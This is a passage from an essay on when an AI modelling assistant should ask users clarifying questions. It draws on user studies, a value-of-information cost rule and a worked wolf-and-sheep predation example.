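A second language model could check the result in place of the user. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) proposes a method in which one model translates the formal text back into plain English without seeing the original, and another judges whether the two versions mean the same. For the pasture, this would probably expose reading C, in which the sheep survives. But "a wolf eats a sheep" is a good translation of sheep + wolf → wolf, and it would match the ecologist's sentence, so the judge would have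 no reason to mention wolf births.

### What users can answer

A question helps only if the user knows the answer. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured how often users answered correctly in a product search. Participants read a product description, which then disappeared, and answered questions of the form "Is this relevant to the product you are looking for?" In one group, 73% of the answers were correct, 17% were wrong and 10% were "not sure". In a second group, the figures were 78%, 12% and 10%. Participants answered a few questions wrong almost every time, which suggests that the wording caused some of the errors.

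An ecologist should know the pasture better than these participants remembered their assigned products. But some questions about a simulation are much harder to answer than questions about a product. Many people who know wolves well couldn't say whether predation follows a type II functional response, though the answer could matter a great deal to the simulation. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with software tasks, distinguishes whether an answer would affect the result from whether the user can realistically give it. A small language model trained to consider both matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

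NetLogo Chat asks the user questions before writing code, and suggests answers to choose from. Many participants liked this, especially the experts. One said ChatGPT had assumed what he wanted, whereas NetLogo Chat made him specify his assumptions and think more about the code. A novice found both assistants useless because they presumed some knowledge of NetLogo. These opinions are fairly weak evidence for asking, since everyone used ChatGPT first and then gave their views on NetLogo Chat to the people who had built it.

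An assistant can also ask a sensible question but miss the important one. Chen and colleagues illustrate their system with a user who requests "a predation model". NetLogo Chat asks which species to include and suggests wolves and sheep. It then searches NetLogo's documentation for a wolf-sheep model to use as an example. The example would probably determine how eating affects the number of wolves, and the user might never learn that there were other options.

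There is better evidence that answers improve the result. In the dissertation *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, Tix (2024) had 65 people request 71 short documents, such as letters and reports. A language model asked three questions about each request, then wrote one version using the answers and one without them. Participants preferred the version that used their answers for 41 documents and the other version for 25, and had no preference for 5. Of the 65 people, 49 agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in a new way, and 39 disagreed that answering was annoying. But the participants had volunteered, and people abandoned 14 of the 89 documents they started, so other users may be less patient.

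The advantage shrank when participants could revise both versions. Of the 36 documents they chose to revise, they preferred the version written with answers for 18 and the other version for 13, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that correcting a draft might work almost as well as answering questions first. However, errors in a letter are much easier to notice than a missing wolf on the right side of a reaction. One participant, for example, complained that a version written without the answers had turned an event into a costume party.

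### A conversation about food in Sudan

Before today's language models existed, researchers built systems that construct models through conversation. *Conversational Agents for Complex Collaborative Tasks* (Allen, Galescu and colleagues, 2020) describes one, the Collaborative World Modeling System (CWMS), which connects a dialogue program to existing simulators of crops, food trade and prices.

In a sample conversation, a user asks CWMS to analyse food insecurity in Sudan in the following year. "Food insecurity" could refer to several measurable quantities, so CWMS asks, "Should we look at child malnourishment rates?" The user agrees. CWMS then asks whether to compute a baseline from the available data, and when the user agrees again, CWMS reports that about 39% of children are malnourished.

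The user then asks what would happen in an El Niño year, when a warmer Pacific changes the weather in many regions. CWMS presents a plan that uses 30 years of weather data and asks whether it looks good. The user says yes, and CWMS reports that the percentage of malnourished children "increases by 5%". The user then asks about changing the planting date. CWMS offers to run simulations with different dates, and the user accepts. According to *Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving*, by Allen, Teng and Galescu, the system tries dates a week apart, from a month before the usual date to a month after it. Planting a week earlier than usual gives the best result.

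The question about malnourishment is a good template for a question about "eat". It replaces a loose term with a quantity that the simulators can compute, and it comes before any simulation runs. But it proposes only one reading. The user says yes to this and to every other question in the conversation, so there's no sign that asking corrected a mistake.

CWMS did not ask about two other ambiguities. If 39% "increases by 5%", the result could be 44% or about 41%. The "best" planting date apparently means the one with the highest crop yield, although the conversation began with malnourished children.

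A related system for biologists comes closer to correcting a reading. In one example, the user wants to explain how a drug reduces the amount of the protein SMURF2. The model already includes the fact that the drug inhibits another protein, TGFBR1. When the user adds "TGFBR1 activates SMAD2", the system accepts the sentence but points out that an activity seems to be missing and suggests "Active TGFBR1 activates SMAD2".

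The user adopts the suggestion and adds that active SMAD2 increases the amount of SMURF2. In the finished model, the drug reduces SMURF2. With the original sentence, inhibited TGFBR1 could presumably still have activated SMAD2, and the drug would have had no effect. The system gives the reason for its doubt and offers a sentence that would resolve it, rather than asking what "activates" means.

These systems also make better use of answers than the fine-tuned Mistral, which often lost the rest of a model when a user corrected one reaction. *Natural Language Dialogue for Building and Learning Models and Structures*, by Perera, Allen and colleagues, describes a dialogue program that records what the user and the system have proposed, accepted and rejected. Once they settle a side issue, the program can return to the interrupted plan. A current language model could keep a similar record and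 attach each answer to the reaction it affects.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the system's guess is right with probability p, and a wrong model costs the user L minutes. The expected loss from guessing is then (1 − p) · L. A question costs c minutes. If the reading is right with probability r after the question, the expected cost of asking is c + (1 − r) · L. Asking is cheaper when

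c + (1 − r) · L < (1 − p) · L

which simplifies to

(r − p) · L > c

Suppose a wrong model costs an hour and a question costs two minutes, so L = 60 and c = 2:

| Case | p | r | Expected saving before the cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ecologist and an unclear sentence | 0.70 | 0.95 | 15 minutes | Yes |
| An ecologist and a nearly clear sentence | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.6 minutes | No |
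| A novice and an unclear sentence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 minutes | No |

Asking the ecologist is worthwhile unless p exceeds about 0.92. Asking the novice wastes two minutes of their time, because their answer is no more reliable than the system's guess.

This is a simple case of the value of information, an idea that decision theorists developed in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the general version to language models in *Value of Information*. For each question it might ask, the model predicts the possible answers and estimates how good its best action would be after each. It asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests that included medical diagnosis and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

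One alternative was to ask whenever the language model's confidence fell below a fixed threshold. No fixed threshold suits every task, because the time a question saves depends on how much time an error wastes. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.95, a question saves 15 minutes on average if an error wastes an hour, but only 1.25 minutes if an error wastes five minutes, which is less time than the question takes.

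*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison between asking and acting immediately. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember users' preferences, derives a version for answers that may be wrong. It also points out that a system can do better by combining the answer with what it already knows than by simply obeying it. Suppose the system is 94% sure of reading B, and a novice whose answers are right 70% of the time chooses A. B is still almost seven times as likely as A. The system would keep B whatever the novice answered, so it shouldn't ask.

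Asking is also useless if every reading leads to the same decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on planning problems for which a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. A good agent asks about the few facts that matter. If the farmer only wants to know whether 20 wolves will shrink the flock at first, the agent doesn't need to ask about wolf births.

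### Putting numbers into the rule

The figures in the table are illustrative, but the product search gives some idea of realistic values. If p = 0.7 and the system falls back on its guess whenever the user is "not sure", the first group's answers would give r = 0.73 + 0.10 · 0.7 = 0.80, and the second group's would give 0.85. If a wrong model wastes an hour, asking the question saves six to nine minutes on average, not counting the time the question itself takes.

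Participants typically needed four to five seconds per answer. A question about population biology would take longer and would interrupt the ecologist's work. Human modellers also spend considerable time asking such questions. In the Nortel project, they spent about as much time understanding the specification and consulting the engineers as they did writing the formal model.

The loss L depends on how quickly the user notices the error. Suppose the ecologist needs five minutes to correct a wrong reading if they notice it at once and an hour if they notice it later. If the ecologist always notices at once, a question that raises the chance of the right reading from 0.7 to 0.95 saves 1.25 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes. If the ecologist notices at once only half the time, L averages 32.5 minutes and the question saves about eight minutes. The argument for asking is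 therefore strongest for people who know their subject but can't read the formal model, because they can answer a question about wolves but would overlook the error in the reaction.

The system also has to estimate p, which is probably the hardest part. A language model that gives reading A in ten out of ten runs may estimate p as close to 1 even when half of its users mean B. Under the rule, it would then not ask the user.

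### How questions affect later checking

Zheng and colleagues found a drawback to asking questions that the rule leaves out. Before seeing the assistant's answer, half of their participants answered two questions, such as whether they wanted to install a lock themselves or have someone do it. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the group without questions. They also spent 55 seconds reading each answer, while the other group spent 81.

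Part of this change was beneficial, since acceptance of correct answers also rose, from 61% to 76%. The assistant adapted its answers to the participants' choices, so the effect of being asked can't be separated from the effect of a better-fitting answer. Participants who were asked questions also named 30% of the errors, compared with 38% for those who weren't, but that difference could be due to chance.

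Participants were more likely to miss errors in the parts that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of the flawed answers with errors in those parts and 43% of those with errors elsewhere. Someone who had chosen to install the lock would see that the answer included it and might overlook the late delivery. Similarly, an ecologist who has just answered a question about wolf births might check that the reaction contains a second wolf and overlook that the sheep is still alive.

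One can add this effect to the rule. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model contains some other error, which wastes an hour if the user accepts it. If a question makes acceptance 13 percentage points more likely, as in this study, it adds 0.3 · 0.13 · 60 = 2.3 minutes to the expected loss. A two-minute question then takes 4.3 minutes of the user's time on average, still far less than the 15 minutes it saves when p is 0.7. But when p is 0.9, the question saves only three minutes, so the system should no longer ask. No one seems to have measured the effect in scientific modelling, where it could be larger or smaller.

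Zheng and colleagues suggest that a system should do extra checks on the parts its questions covered, and show users which requirements it has checked. In the pasture case, after the ecologist answers, the system could check what happens to the sheep as well as the wolves.

### Too many questions

A description with 50 reactions could lead to dozens of questions. In the product search, people answered an average of 11 questions per product when the system silently corrected their wrong answers, and 21 when it didn't, because wrong answers delayed the search. In the exit questionnaire, 14% of the first group and 34% of the second said they had stopped because they were tired of answering. The participants were paid, and a busy scientist might give up much sooner.

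A model that asks better questions can ask fewer of them. M R, Cherep and colleagues (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026) trained a small language model to ask questions about images. They removed details from full descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering those details from a simulated user. In simulated conversations with a fixed number of questions, the share of missing details it recovered rose from 28% to 78%.

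They then asked 76 people to reproduce photographs by describing them and answering as many questions as they liked. With the trained model, participants answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the originals, though the questions were about 21 words longer. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, whereas a scientist who is still working out a theory has no comparable reference.

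For a large model, the system could rank its possible questions by (r − p) · L, ask the few that rank highest and state its assumptions for the rest. One answer may also settle the meaning of several sentences, for example if the ecologist says that no predator breeds in this model.

### Users who are away, and models that guess well

A question can delay the work by much more than two minutes if nobody is there to answer it. If the ecologist leaves 40 descriptions to run overnight and the system stops at the first unclear verb, the ecologist loses the whole night's work to avoid an expected loss of 15 minutes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people complete a task. The system could ask its most valuable questions before the ecologist leaves. If it finds another gap at midnight, it can run both readings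 and ask in the morning, when the ecologist can answer quickly.

Under this rule, the system asks less often as language models get better at guessing and p rises. Questions may still be needed, though, because there is a limit to what a language model can infer from the description. If 70% of the ecologists who would write exactly the same text mean reading B and 30% mean reading A, no language model can be right more than 70% of the time from the text alone. Knowing more about wolves wouldn't raise that figure, although knowing about a particular ecologist's earlier projects could.

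Even when the text determines the right meaning, better models don't always choose it much more often. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing formal specifications for programs. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications with valid syntax, but its share of correct ones was only slightly higher. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may also write better questions and make fewer mistakes with the answers, which would raise r as well as p.

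### A good question about wolves

The rule treats r as given, but it depends heavily on the wording. Consider this question:

> What do you mean by "eat"?

An ecologist might reply that wolves catch sheep and consume them, which is true and doesn't help. "Should predation be autocatalytic?" would identify the right reaction, but only for people who know that the word describes something that promotes its own production. A better question asks about the animals:

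> Your description includes wolf deaths but no wolf births. When a wolf eats a sheep, what happens to the number of wolves?
>
> - It stays the same.
> - It rises by one for every sheep eaten.
> - It rises by one after several sheep. About how many?
> - Something else, or I'm not sure.

The opening explains why the system is asking, as the biologists' system did when it pointed out a missing activity. The options describe events that an ecologist can picture, and each of the first three leads to a definite set of reactions. The third covers the ecologist who needs ten sheep per wolf. The last lets users say they don't know instead of guessing. The system can then use its default reading and mark it as an assumption.

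This wording matches the finding in *Asking What Matters* that answerable questions refer to evidence, ask for something specific, keep a narrow scope and lead to a clear action. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on search systems, also reports that users of a web search engine were more likely to respond to specific questions.

Any list of options can steer the answer. The CWMS question about malnourishment is riskier than a list, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of another measure, and people tend to approve what they see. Marking one option as "recommended" would create the same problem in a list. The system could vary the order of the options so that its guess isn't always first.

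Showing novices how the whole simulation would turn out under each option could lead them to choose the reading with the most attractive curve, even though the simulation is supposed to predict that curve. Before running anything, however, they can know or look up what happens after a wolf eats one meal.

The system shouldn't ask for the rate constant in the same message. In Tix's pilot study, participants saw no value in questions about details such as the name of their organisation, because they could fill those in afterwards. The ecologist can likewise see that a placeholder such as k0 needs a number and add it later, but nothing in sheep + wolf → wolf shows that a birth is missing.
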